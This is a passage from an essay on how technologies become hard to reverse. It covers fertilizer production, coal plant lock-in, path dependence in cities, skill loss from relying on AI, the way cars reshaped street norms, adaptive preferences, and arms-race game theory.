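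The same population could, however, be fed with less Haber–Bosch nitrogen if people ate less meat and farmers wasted less fertilizer. In 2005 the world's farms used about 100 million tonnes of it, while people ate only 17 million tonnes of nitrogen in crops, dairy and meat. Erisman and colleagues also report that the share of applied nitrogen that ends up in cereals fell from about 80 percent in 1960 to about 30 percent in 2000. Livestock consume about three-quarters of the nitrogen in the world's crops, according to TABLE, a platform for research on food systems. The estimates of how many people Haber–Bosch nitrogen feeds are based on how the world farms and eats now. As with electricity, a gradual cut would do less harm than a sudden one.

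An early decision probably could not have prevented this dependence. In his Nobel lecture, Haber said that demand for nitrogen would have to grow from a few hundred thousand tons a year to millions. Chemists had already tried other, less efficient ways of taking it from the air. Haber could not foresee the water pollution and loss of wild species that came with using so much of it, and anyone who had foreseen them would still have had to weigh them against hunger.

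People could still change how they make ammonia. The reaction needs hydrogen, which most producers now get from natural gas or coal, releasing carbon dioxide. They could instead get hydrogen by splitting water with low-carbon electricity, or keep using gas and capture the carbon dioxide. The ammonia would be the same either way, so farmers would not have to learn anything or buy new machinery. This makes changing the method much easier than changing a keyboard layout, which affects everyone who types.

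The sunk costs of existing plants still slow the switch to cleaner ones. Suppose the plant in the earlier example makes ammonia, and a cleaner kind could make the same amount for 11 a year, including the cost of construction. A company that needs a new plant will choose the cleaner kind, because the old kind costs 12, but a company that already has an old plant will keep it, because it costs only 10 to run. Unless the government makes up the difference, the old plants will stay in use until they wear out.

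Even a complete change in how nitrogen fertilizer is made would leave most of its emissions in place. World Economic Forum's *Fertiliser emissions could be cut to ‘one-fifth of current levels’ by 2050* (2023) describes a study in which only a third of these emissions come from making the fertilizer. The other two-thirds come from using it, and cleaner hydrogen would not reduce them. Cutting emissions to one-fifth of current levels therefore requires changes on farms as well. When people can't give up a technology's function, they also keep some of its harms, although they can often reduce them.

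### Power plants and carbon lock-in

In *Understanding Carbon Lock-In* (2000), Gregory Unruh argued that industrial economies had become locked into fossil fuels because technologies and institutions grew up together. As companies built power stations and pipelines, governments regulated and came to support the growing system, and people adapted their habits to what it could supply. Increasing returns made the established system cheaper, and the institutions around it made alternatives harder to introduce. Unruh used this to explain why cleaner technologies could spread slowly even when they seemed worth adopting.

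Researchers have since tried to measure the physical part of this lock-in by estimating "committed emissions", the carbon dioxide that existing equipment will release if its owners use it as they have so far and retire it at the usual age. For a single plant, this is its yearly emissions multiplied by the years it has left. A coal plant that emits 4 million tonnes a year, is 11 years old and will close at 40 has committed emissions of 4 × 29 = 116 million tonnes. Closing it at 30 would cut this by 40 million tonnes, to 76 million. Closing a similar plant that is already 39 would save at most 4 million.

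*Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the power plants, factories, vehicles and buildings in place in 2018 would emit 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the rest of their normal operating lives. Electricity infrastructure accounts for 358 billion of that. At the time, scientists estimated that the world could emit another 420 to 580 billion tonnes and still have a reasonable chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. Existing equipment was therefore enough to exceed that amount, even if nobody built any more.

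The total depends heavily on when plants close. Tong and colleagues find that shortening the life of existing power and industrial equipment by five years would avoid about 70 to 100 billion tonnes. They calculate that staying within the 1.5 °C budget, if no new equipment is built, would require owners to close these plants after less than 25 years instead of 40, or run them at less than 30 percent of capacity. In 2018 the average coal plant was 11 years old in China and almost 40 in the United States, so early retirement would avoid much more emissions in China.

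More recently, *Forecasting coal power plant retirement ages and lock-in with random forest regression* used 2022 data to put the figure for coal at 278 billion tonnes, assuming that plants last 40 to 50 years. This includes 450 gigawatts of planned capacity on top of the 2,000 gigawatts that already existed, so it overstates what existing coal plants had committed. Because it also excludes gas and oil, comparing the two estimates doesn't show whether the commitment has risen or fallen.

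Committed emissions are forecasts of what will happen if nobody changes course, so they are less final than the word "committed" suggests. Owners would also lose surprisingly little money by closing plants early, compared with the emissions involved. Tong and colleagues estimate that power and industrial equipment was worth roughly 5 trillion dollars and accounted for 519 billion tonnes of committed emissions, or about 10 dollars of equipment per tonne. Transport equipment was worth about two-thirds of a total of 22 trillion dollars but accounted for only 64 billion tonnes, or about 230 dollars per tonne. Scrapping power plants early would therefore cost much less per tonne than scrapping cars. But this calculation leaves out the cost of replacing the electricity and the losses of workers and towns that depend on a plant.

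Those who stand to lose from a change can also be well placed to resist it. A power plant is stranded if it loses its value before the end of its normal life. *Plant conversions and abatement technologies cannot prevent stranding of power plant assets* concludes that, if the world is to limit warming to 2 °C, converting plants or fitting equipment to reduce emissions won't be enough to avoid this. *Concentration of asset owners exposed to power sector stranded assets* warns that concentrated ownership of these plants may lead to resistance to climate policy. This kind of lock-in depends on will, because a government could close the plants but may not want to fight their owners.

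A technology can lose its economic purpose while its plants remain, as recent data on coal illustrate. In 2025 the world added 97.4 gigawatts of coal capacity, the second-highest total on record, while electricity generation from coal fell by 0.6 percent. Global Energy Monitor's *Boom and Bust Coal 2026* (2026) attributes the difference partly to wind and solar power, which met most or all of the new demand in China and India. It describes coal plants as increasingly a form of insurance for the power system. This roughly fits Dixit's model, in which an existing plant may be worth keeping even when it earns little, if fuel prices and demand are hard to predict. Using plants less also lowers committed emissions. Tong and colleagues estimate that reducing the utilization of plants and factories by about nine percentage points has roughly the same effect as closing them five years earlier.

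Retirements have nevertheless slowed. Hummer (2026) reports in *New data insights* that owners closed only 4.9 gigawatts of coal capacity in the first half of 2026, the least in any half-year since records began in 2015. That is about 0.25% of the world's coal fleet. Proposed plants are easier to abandon than existing ones, and developers shelved or cancelled 49 of them in the same six months. Only 32 countries were still planning or building coal power, down from 64 in 2016. However, Locke writes in *From the Executive Director* that demand from AI data centres has helped put the United States ahead of all other countries in planned gas plants.

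A plant becomes gradually harder to abandon during construction, because part of the cost is sunk before it opens. If the investor in the earlier example has already spent 30 of the 40, finishing the plant costs only another 10 and is worthwhile at any price above 10.5. This may help explain why projects survive long after the original case for them has weakened. South Africa, for example, completed the last unit of its Kusile coal plant in 2025, more than a decade after the planned start in 2011. A government that wants to keep its options open should therefore review a project before construction begins, not only before the plant starts operating.

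People can keep using electricity while changing how they generate it, as with ammonia. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that new clean power sources avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025 and helped to reduce the power sector's emissions by 0.9 percent. But people can't easily undo the effects of delay, because closing a coal plant stops its emissions without removing the carbon dioxide it has already released. The paper projects that by 2029 the world will have used up its remaining carbon budget for an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5 °C.

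### Natural experiments on cities

It is hard to tell from a single city whether people stay because of its history or because of lasting natural advantages, such as a good harbour. Three well-known studies try to separate these explanations by looking at events that changed a place's history or its natural advantages, but not both.

Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, studied places in the United States where rapids or falls forced boats to stop. Traders unloaded their goods there and carried them overland, and towns grew up to serve them. Many of these sites, including Richmond, Virginia, lie along the fall line, where rivers drop from higher ground to the coastal plain of the South and the Mid-Atlantic. Railways and better roads made the carrying places obsolete long ago, yet Bleakley and Lin find that population density is still higher around them than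 at other points along the same rivers or fall line.

This design detects path dependence well because the original advantage has disappeared. If natural advantages alone determined where people live, the towns should have shrunk. Bleakley and Lin favour increasing returns as the explanation, meaning that people and firms stay because others are there. Sunk costs alone are not a convincing explanation, because most of the early buildings wore out and people had to decide whether to replace them. The sites could have some other advantage that still matters. The comparison with nearby places makes this less likely, since those places share much of the same climate, soil and access to water, but it can't rule it out.

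The study of Japan seems to point the other way. American bombing in the Second World War destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 cities. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) compared how badly these cities were damaged with how quickly they grew afterwards. Most returned to their former rank by size among Japanese cities within about 15 years. If a temporary shock could easily push a city onto a different path, some of the most heavily damaged cities should have stayed small.

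Davis and Weinstein take this as evidence that lasting features of a location matter a great deal. The result fits that explanation well, but it also fits a version of path dependence. Bombing destroyed buildings but not property rights, railway connections or people's knowledge of where the city had been. A family that expected its neighbours and employers to return had good reason to return as well. Similarly, in Arthur's model, a technology that is far ahead can lose many users and still win if its lead stays above the threshold. The Japanese evidence is therefore strong against the idea that buildings hold a city in place, but weak against path dependence in general.

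Testing whether shared expectations keep a city where it is requires a case in which those expectations also collapsed. *Resetting the Urban Network* (Michaels and Rauch 2018) uses the end of the Western Roman Empire, after which town life largely disappeared in Britain but continued in France. When towns grew again in the Middle Ages, those in France were more often on the old Roman sites, and the difference is still visible today. Britain's new towns had better access to navigable water, then the cheapest way to move heavy goods, while many French towns remained without such access.

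Michaels and Rauch's study comes closer than the other two to showing that path dependence can be harmful as well as persistent. Medieval French towns appear to have missed a real advantage for centuries, whereas the people of a portage town may lose little by staying, because a modern city no longer depends on its river. But the study compares only two countries, which also differed in other ways. For instance, the church kept bishops in many of the French towns, and the two countries' political histories diverged. Michaels and Rauch can compare many towns within each country, but they have only one collapse to study.

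The studies suggest that the physical parts of a city are easier to replace than people's reasons for being in the same place as everyone else. Japanese cities recovered after losing their buildings, and American cities survived after losing their original purpose. In Los Angeles, the areas around the streetcar tracks stayed dense after the tracks were torn up. British towns moved only after urban life had broken down. This evidence is about locations rather than technologies, so we should be careful about applying it to cars or power plants. Still, it suggests that a government trying to undo an established arrangement should spend less effort on removing the old equipment and more on getting many people to change at the same time.

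## How skills, norms and the memory of alternatives disappear

Getting many people to change at the same time is harder if they have forgotten how to live any other way. When a tool takes over a task, people practise the task less and may lose the ability to do it themselves, which researchers call deskilling. They may also stop thinking of the older way as a real option, or come to see it as wrong.

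A lost skill makes a technology irreversible only if people can't relearn it, so the size of a decline matters less than how long it would take to undo. A translator who has relied on software for five years may need a few months of practice before she can work without it. But if every translator of a language has retired without training a successor, recovery could take decades.

### A model of deskilling

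Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe the process with two equations. In the first, H is people's ability at a task, from 0 for none to 1 for full mastery, and D is the share of the work that they hand over to AI:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The left-hand side is the rate at which ability changes. The first term on the right is learning, and α sets its speed. People learn only from the share of work they still do themselves, which is 1 − D. The factor H + ε makes learning faster for people who already know something. The small number ε (0.01 in the basic version) represents what education can teach a complete beginner. The factor 1 − H slows learning as people approach mastery. The last term is forgetting, which happens at a rate β and increases with both people's ability and the share of work they delegate.

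If people always delegate the same share, their ability settles at the level where learning and forgetting balance. The next table shows this level for α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, values invented for illustration.

| Share of work delegated | Ability that remains |
|---|---|
| 20% | 88% |
| 50% | 51% |
| 67% | 10% |
| 80% | 1% |

Ability collapses when the delegated share approaches α / (α + β), where α is the rate of learning and β is the rate of forgetting. Here that share is two-thirds. If people forgot fifty times more slowly than they learned, they could delegate about 98 percent of the work before this happened. The amount of work people can delegate without losing a skill therefore depends on how fast they forget it relative to how fast they learn it.

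The second equation describes how much people delegate. They delegate more when the AI is better at the task than they are, and when other people delegate. This creates a feedback loop, because delegating makes people worse at the task, which gives them more reason to delegate. As long as the AI is worse than a fully skilled person, there are two stable states: people keep all their ability and delegate nothing, or they delegate everything and have no ability left.

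Park and colleagues also simulate 100 people whose behaviour varies at random and find that their average ability drops sharply once the AI is about 85 percent as capable as an expert. People keep 59 percent of their ability when the AI is at 85 percent, but only 16 percent when it is at 90 percent. The threshold varies between about 82 and 92 percent depending on the assumptions.

This threshold is weak evidence about the real world. The paper is a preprint, and Park and colleagues concede that the data support their rates of forgetting but not the threshold or the two stable states. The rates are also weakly supported, because some forgetting rate β can always be found to reproduce a single observed decline, and that is how they chose β for each of four fields, including aviation and colonoscopy.

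Their main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model fits these scores closely, but its proxy for delegation is the share of people who use the internet. That is a very crude measure of how much thinking students hand over to machines, and the data end in the year ChatGPT came out. Many other things that affect schools changed over the same period. The test also uses only the first equation and takes internet use as given, so it can't show whether the feedback loop exists.

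The model also provides less support for irreversibility than Park and colleagues suggest. They write that a society that delegated an ability for a decade would need centuries to recover it. But if people stop delegating, D is 0, the forgetting term disappears, and ability can only rise. Recovery starts slowly and speeds up as people have more to build on. With ε at 0.01, getting from nothing to half of full ability takes about 4.6/α. Park and colleagues get 100/α, more than twenty times as long, because they estimate the recovery time from the slow initial rate, as 1/(αε). In their own simulations, recovery takes 28 to 78 time units, which would amount to centuries only if each unit lasted several years.

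In this model, people keep relying on the AI because it is still available and still better than they are. This is lock-in rather than practical irreversibility, because a group determined to give up the AI could relearn the skill. They could not if ε is zero, because then nobody can teach the skill and nobody has written it down. Park and colleagues sensibly recommend protecting training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships. They also recommend that people do some work without AI, but by their own numbers people would have to do a lot of their work this way. With an AI that is 90 percent as capable as an expert, one AI-free day a week raises the remaining ability from 16 to 31 percent, and two days raise it to 53 percent.

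### What happens when people lose access to AI

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using AI that highlights suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after this change. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each (Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards, a difference of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

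The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and the patients differed between them. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some of these differences and still found a decline, but they did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that two other measures did not fall significantly, which critics consider hard to reconcile with a loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds for one measure, the average number of adenomas per patient, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That is about the same proportional drop as in the main result, though it could more easily be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change, but these are rare.

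The Polish doctors were also still using AI with other patients, so the study couldn't show whether they would recover without it. A Norwegian trial came closer by following 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before using AI, 26.7 percent while using it and 27.2 percent after giving it up. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it, but the difference between the first and last phases almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy.

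Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. That is possible, but their trial never tested the doctors' unaided ability during the AI phase, so there may have been no decline to recover from. The trial also can't rule out a lasting loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors extends to a drop from 28 to about 23 percent, almost as large as the one in Poland.

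Other evidence from the same field is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

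Most other studies are about learning rather than losing a skill one already has. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students one of two AI tutors, or none, while they practised mathematics. Compared with the control group, students with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 got 48 percent better grades during practice, but 17 percent worse grades once they lost access. A version designed to protect learning raised practice grades by 127 percent and largely avoided the later harm. The students with the ordinary chatbot probably didn't forget any mathematics, but learned less than they would have by struggling through the problems. We can't tell from this result how quickly they could catch up.

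Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found something similar among 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar software library. Half of them could use an AI assistant capable of writing all the code. On a 27-point quiz immediately afterwards, taken without AI, they scored 4.15 points lower than the other half, and they hadn't finished the task significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill people most need for checking AI-written code. Those who mainly had the AI write or fix their code averaged below 40 percent, while those who asked it to explain things averaged 65 percent or more. But these groups had two to seven members each, and the programmers chose how to use the AI.

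A few minutes of AI help can make people perform worse once it is removed. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve a dozen fraction problems with or without an AI that already had the answers, then removed the AI without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used AI got 57 percent right, while the others got 74 percent right. However, the study excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants in the AI group could avoid exclusion by copying the AI's answers. A second experiment with 585 people fixed this, and the gap shrank to 71 against 77 percent.

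People don't forget how to subtract fractions in a quarter of an hour. The control group had just had more practice, and those who lost the AI may also have put in less effort, since they were paid the same whether or not they answered correctly. In the first experiment, they skipped 20 percent of the final problems, compared with 11 percent for the control group, but the second experiment found no clear difference in skipping. Both explanations suggest that the effect of a single session would be easy to reverse. The effect could be more serious if people had the same experience every day for years, but an experiment this short can't show whether it would be.

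*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) covers a longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao can't see who used AI, so he looks for a pattern it might leave, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among most users, a stronger pattern was associated with slightly slower improvement, a difference of about 6 percent of the average gain. He found no clear association among users who had qualified for contests that ban AI. One possible reason is that people who use AI to avoid practising don't qualify.

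Using AI can also leave people more capable without it. Yao describes a study of call-centre workers whose AI assistant sometimes went down. During these outages, they still handled chats faster than before they had the assistant. In another study, patent lawyers spent three months with AI and then did a task without it. Senior lawyers did better than a control group, while junior lawyers were no better on average but more likely to do either well or badly.

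The studies give fairly good evidence that people learn less when AI does the work for them, and weaker evidence that experts get worse at what they could already do. They don't show that AI has destroyed a skill beyond recovery. The slower danger is that too few beginners become experts. If careers lasted 30 years, experts' ages were evenly spread, and nobody new learned a certain skill from now on, half the experts would still be working in 15 years and none in 30. Performance might look fine throughout because AI would be doing more of the work, so an employer who sees only the finished work could easily miss the decline. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people did better on logic puzzles while using AI than they did afterwards on their own.

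### How American streets became places for cars

A society can keep all the skills needed for an older way of life and still be unable to imagine returning to it. In the 1920s, Americans changed their minds about where people should walk, even though their ability to walk had not changed.

Early in the twentieth century, city streets were public spaces where pedestrians crossed wherever they liked and children played. Drivers were newcomers who had to watch out for everyone else, and when cars began killing large numbers of people, many city residents blamed the drivers. The historian Peter Norton argues in *Fighting Traffic* (2008) that people had to accept streets as places for cars before cities could be rebuilt around driving. On his account, this change in norms came before the car-dependent suburbs and helped make them possible.

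In 1923, more than 42,000 people in Cincinnati, about a tenth of the city's population, signed a petition to require every car to have a governor, a device that would limit its speed to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and their allies campaigned hard against the proposal, and voters rejected it. Norton treats the fight as a turning point because it showed the industry that public anger about traffic deaths could lead to limits on the cars themselves.

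Car makers, dealers and motoring clubs then blamed the deaths on careless pedestrians. During the 1920s, motoring clubs and safety campaigns spread the existing word "jaywalker". A "jay" was an unsophisticated person from the countryside, so a jaywalker was someone too ignorant to know how to walk in a city. Cities also passed rules requiring pedestrians to use crossings. Ridicule made these rules easier to enforce, because other pedestrians could shame offenders when no police officer was watching. Once people accepted that pedestrians didn't belong in the road, they were more likely to respond to a death by telling children to be careful than by asking for slower cars.

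The Cincinnati vote is better evidence of what an organised industry can do while norms are unsettled than of the power of small accidents to settle the future of American cities. The proposal lost, but if it had won, drivers would have been stuck at 25 miles an hour even on empty country roads, so they would have had good reason to get it repealed. The number of cars in the United States also rose from about 8 million to about 23 million between 1920 and 1930. As more voters became drivers, some of this shift in attitudes would probably have happened without any campaign. The episode also fails David's test for path dependence, because the dealers were aiming at the same consequences that now interest us.

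The norm against jaywalking was less inevitable than the arrival of the car. Britain also has tens of millions of cars, but it never made jaywalking a general offence. In 2023, California stopped police from fining most people for crossing safely outside a crosswalk, and New York City legalised jaywalking the following year. These laws were fairly easy to change, but changing them left the roads as wide and the shops as far away as before.

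### Forgetting what used to be normal

Few people alive today have seen an American city where pedestrians walked freely in the streets. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a similar problem in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995). He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses against them. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and takes those as its baseline.

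Suppose a fish stock falls by 20 percent in each generation. After five generations, only 33 percent of the fish (0.8⁵) are left, but each generation has seen a loss of only one-fifth. A government that tries to restore the stock its oldest advisers remember will set its target far too low.

Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) tested this idea by interviewing 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. Old fishers named about five times as many depleted species as young fishers did. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common there, even though older people in the same communities remembered them. Such interviews are not conclusive, because old people may exaggerate how good things used to be. Sarah Papworth and colleagues (2009) therefore argued that researchers should also check people's memories against records of past conditions.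 They distinguished younger people who never knew the earlier conditions from older people who have forgotten them.

Adults can adjust their idea of normal within a few years. Frances Moore and colleagues (2019) analysed over two billion Twitter posts and found that people commented less on unusual temperatures after experiencing them repeatedly. Their sense of normal weather seemed to be based on roughly the previous two to eight years. Yet these temperatures still made people's posts more negative, even after people had stopped remarking on them. People can therefore stop noticing a change while it continues to make them unhappy, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that nobody is worse off.

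All of these studies are about nature, and technology may be different. Nobody counted most of the fish, but many people photographed and filmed the streets of 1910, so anyone can find out in a few minutes what those streets were like. However, records preserve the knowledge that an alternative existed better than the sense that it is worth considering. The information may not have much effect if people see the old street as a curiosity instead of something their own city could have.

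### How technology changes moral standards

Even someone who remembers the alternative perfectly may come to disapprove of it, because new technologies can change the moral standards that people use to judge them. The Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra calls this technomoral change. An assessment made before a technology arrives may therefore rely on values that people won't hold once they have lived with it.

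John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra's *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (2023) identifies six ways this can happen. The next table lists them with examples.

| What the technology does | Example |
|---|---|
| Adds options | Once parents can test for a genetic disease, others may hold them responsible for not testing |
| Changes the cost of a decision | When people can send money abroad in a minute, refusing to help is harder to excuse |
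| Enables new relationships | People who grow attached to a chatbot may wonder whether they owe it anything |
| Changes what people expect of each other | Once everyone carries a phone, taking a week to reply seems rude |
| Changes the balance of power | Contraception that women control makes them less dependent on men's cooperation |
| Changes how people see things | Ultrasound images lead many parents to think of a fetus as a baby much earlier |

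Several of these can work together. Faster cars made stopping a greater inconvenience for drivers, which changed what they expected of pedestrians. Drivers also had more power to enforce those expectations, because a collision would hurt the pedestrian far more than the driver. The word "jaywalker" then changed how onlookers saw the person who got hit.

Danaher and Sætra's taxonomy is useful for finding effects that a safety assessment would miss, but it doesn't predict which of them will happen or how long they will last. It covers changes for the better as well as for the worse. This makes governance awkward, because if people's values are going to change, it is unclear whose values we should use to judge the technology.

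### If later generations approve, has anything been lost?

If a technology changes people's values, nearly everyone may prefer the new arrangement once those who would have objected have died. That preference may not show that the change did no harm, because people can stop wanting what they can't have. Philosophers call such preferences adaptive. The political theorist Jon Elster discussed them in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they were sour anyway. The fox sincerely doesn't want the grapes, but only because he couldn't have them, so his opinion isn't evidence of how they taste.

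The same may be true of a whole society. Suppose 90 percent of people approve of whatever transport system they grew up with. If a survey in a city built for cars finds 90 percent approval, that isn't evidence that the city chose well, because a survey would have found the same approval if the city had chosen trams. Approval is evidence for a choice only to the extent that people would have been less satisfied with a worse one.

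Contraception is a counterexample. The birth-control pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, when many Americans thought that sex outside marriage was wrong and that a woman's career should come second to her family. The pill helped to change both attitudes. In *The Power of the Pill*, Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz (2002) found that young women with earlier legal access to it married later and were more likely to enter professions such as law and medicine. Someone from 1950 might have considered the result a moral disaster, but few people today would think that a good reason to ban the pill.

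The earlier values were also adapted to their circumstances. People condemned sex outside marriage partly because it could easily lead to a pregnancy that would ruin a woman's prospects, and the pill removed much of that risk. If we dismiss the later generation's approval because its circumstances shaped it, we must dismiss the earlier generation's disapproval for the same reason. Circumstances shape everyone's preferences, so a technology's influence on them isn't enough to discredit them.

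A better test is to ask people who have lived both ways. Millions of women who had grown up without the pill chose to take it, and their choice is good evidence because they could stop whenever they wanted. But a commuter in a city built for cars can't get back the nearby shops and frequent buses by giving up her own car. Also, a woman who takes the pill bears most of its side effects herself, whereas many of the people killed by cars in the 1920s were pedestrians.

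This test doesn't always give a clear answer. Cincinnati's voters had known the streets both before and after cars arrived, and they rejected the speed governor. Their vote is better evidence in favour of fast cars than the approval of people born in 1980. But it came after a one-sided campaign, and children couldn't vote. People who know both ways of life also tend to know the new one only in its early form, and nobody in 1923 had seen a city after decades of building for cars.

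Losing a skill is another reason approval can become less informative. Someone who never learned to find errors in code can sincerely prefer to let an AI write it, but can't reliably judge the code's quality. The most useful judgments come from people who became competent before they had AI and have since used it a great deal, and most of them will retire within a few decades. Finding a comparison group is already difficult. In two of Shen and Tamkin's early pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

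## Why competition keeps technologies in use, and when societies have given them up

A programmer who works without AI while others use it may finish last. Companies and states face the same problem, because one that gives up a useful technology alone falls behind those that keep it. Competition can therefore keep a technology in use even when people still have the older skills, remember the older way of life and would rather return to it.

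### A game between two states

Suppose two states are deciding whether to adopt a new weapon. The table gives invented payoffs, with state A's first.

| | B abstains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A adopts | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by adopting, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B abstains, and 2 instead of 0 if B adopts. B is in the same position, so both adopt and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both abstained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

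Once both states have the weapon, neither will give it up alone, because doing so would cut its payoff from 2 to 0. This kind of lock-in differs from that of a power plant or a spread-out city. Both states would gain by giving up the weapon together, so whether the change is practically irreversible depends on whether the "motivated group" trying to reverse it includes both of them.

An agreement can help if the states can detect cheating. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, and the cheat then pays a penalty F. If the other state keeps the agreement, cheating brings 4 − pF instead of 3, so it stops paying once

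p × F > 1.

With a penalty of 3, for example, inspectors need to catch more than one cheat in three.

Trust still matters, because A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If B cheats, A gets 0 by abstaining and 2 − pF by cheating, so an A that expects B to cheat will cheat too unless pF is above 2. When pF is between 1 and 2, mutual abstention and mutual cheating are both stable. If pF is 1.2, A should abstain only if it thinks B is more than 80 percent likely to abstain. If pF is 1.5, the threshold falls to 50 percent.

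Somebody also has to impose the penalty. There is no world government, so the penalty is often that the other state adopts the weapon too. Suppose the game repeats every year, and once inspectors catch a cheat, both states adopt and get 2 a year from then on. The cheat gets 1 more a year than by complying until it is discovered, and 1 less a year afterwards. At 5 percent interest, cheating leaves a state worse off on average if the chance of discovery exceeds 5 percent a year. So fairly weak inspections can be enough if the honest state can catch up. If a short head start gives the cheat a lead that nobody can close, the threat to adopt the weapon in response won't deter cheating.

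### Dafoe's theory of military and economic competition

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops and shapes society largely independently of what people choose. Most historians who study particular inventions reject it, because they find people arguing, changing their minds and trying approaches that fail. Scholars who study whole centuries are more sympathetic to it, because they find trends that nobody seems to control.

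The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who later joined Google DeepMind, argued in 2015 that both views can be right, each at its own scale. A group can ignore a new technology for a while or use it however it likes. But if a rival uses it to become richer or militarily stronger, the group must eventually follow or lose its resources to the rival. Dafoe told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that technology only opens the door, and military and economic competition "forces us through".

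Competition can have this effect even when wars are rare. Dafoe compares governments to aircraft designers, who test wings in a wind tunnel instead of building planes to see which ones crash. A government can likewise anticipate that it would lose a war and reform before anyone attacks. A historian reading its records might find only officials who believed in modernisation, and overlook the competition that gave them reason to believe in it.

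The theory works best for large groups over long periods, and for technologies that add to wealth or military power. It applies less well to a country that faces no serious rival, or one that rivals can't easily reach. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although appeals to national security still strongly influence domestic politics.

Some statistical evidence supports him. *Technological Change and the International System* analyses more than 90,000 observations of how quickly countries adopted twenty important technologies over the past two centuries. According to a summary by Poliscidata, countries adopted them faster when power was spread more evenly among states, which makes competition more intense. Changes in the distribution of power came before changes in adoption, as we would expect if competition were the cause. But a study of adoption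 can't show that competition stops countries from giving technologies up, and many other changes over those two centuries may also have affected adoption.

A weakness of Dafoe's theory is that "eventually" sets no time limit. If a society goes without a technology for two hundred years and then adopts it under pressure, Dafoe can count this as support, even though several generations lived as they chose. For policymakers, how long competition takes to force adoption matters at least as much as whether it does.

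### Is the course of AI already settled?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) take a much stronger position in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses, and that attempts to stop a technology only delay it. They think any nation that rejects AI will fall far behind. They also expect AI that replaces workers to win out over AI that assists them, because a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

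Much of their case rests on simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. *Convergence*, a chapter of Kevin Kelly's *What Technology Wants* (2010), gives many more examples, including 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Edison. In 70 percent of the cases in one study of patent disputes, both sides could prove that they had a working model within a year of each other. Patent disputes overrepresent near-simultaneous inventions, however, because inventors who worked decades apart would not have had a dispute.

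Kelly also cites the psychologist Dean Simonton, who examined 1,546 discoveries and counted how many people had made each one independently. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare chance events produce. This suggests that individual inventors are replaceable, but also that some inventions never get made. If each possible discovery has one discoverer on average, a Poisson distribution implies that 26 percent have two or more, 37 percent have exactly one, and 37 percent have none. A catalogue of past discoveries leaves out the ones nobody made, so it makes invention look more certain than it was.

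Even if an invention is certain to appear, people may not use it. During the Second World War, six teams working in secret in four countries found the same formula for whether a nuclear chain reaction can sustain itself. According to Kelly, only two teams used it in their experiments, and only one of those built a bomb. He concludes that the formula was inevitable in the abstract, but each country's use of it was not.

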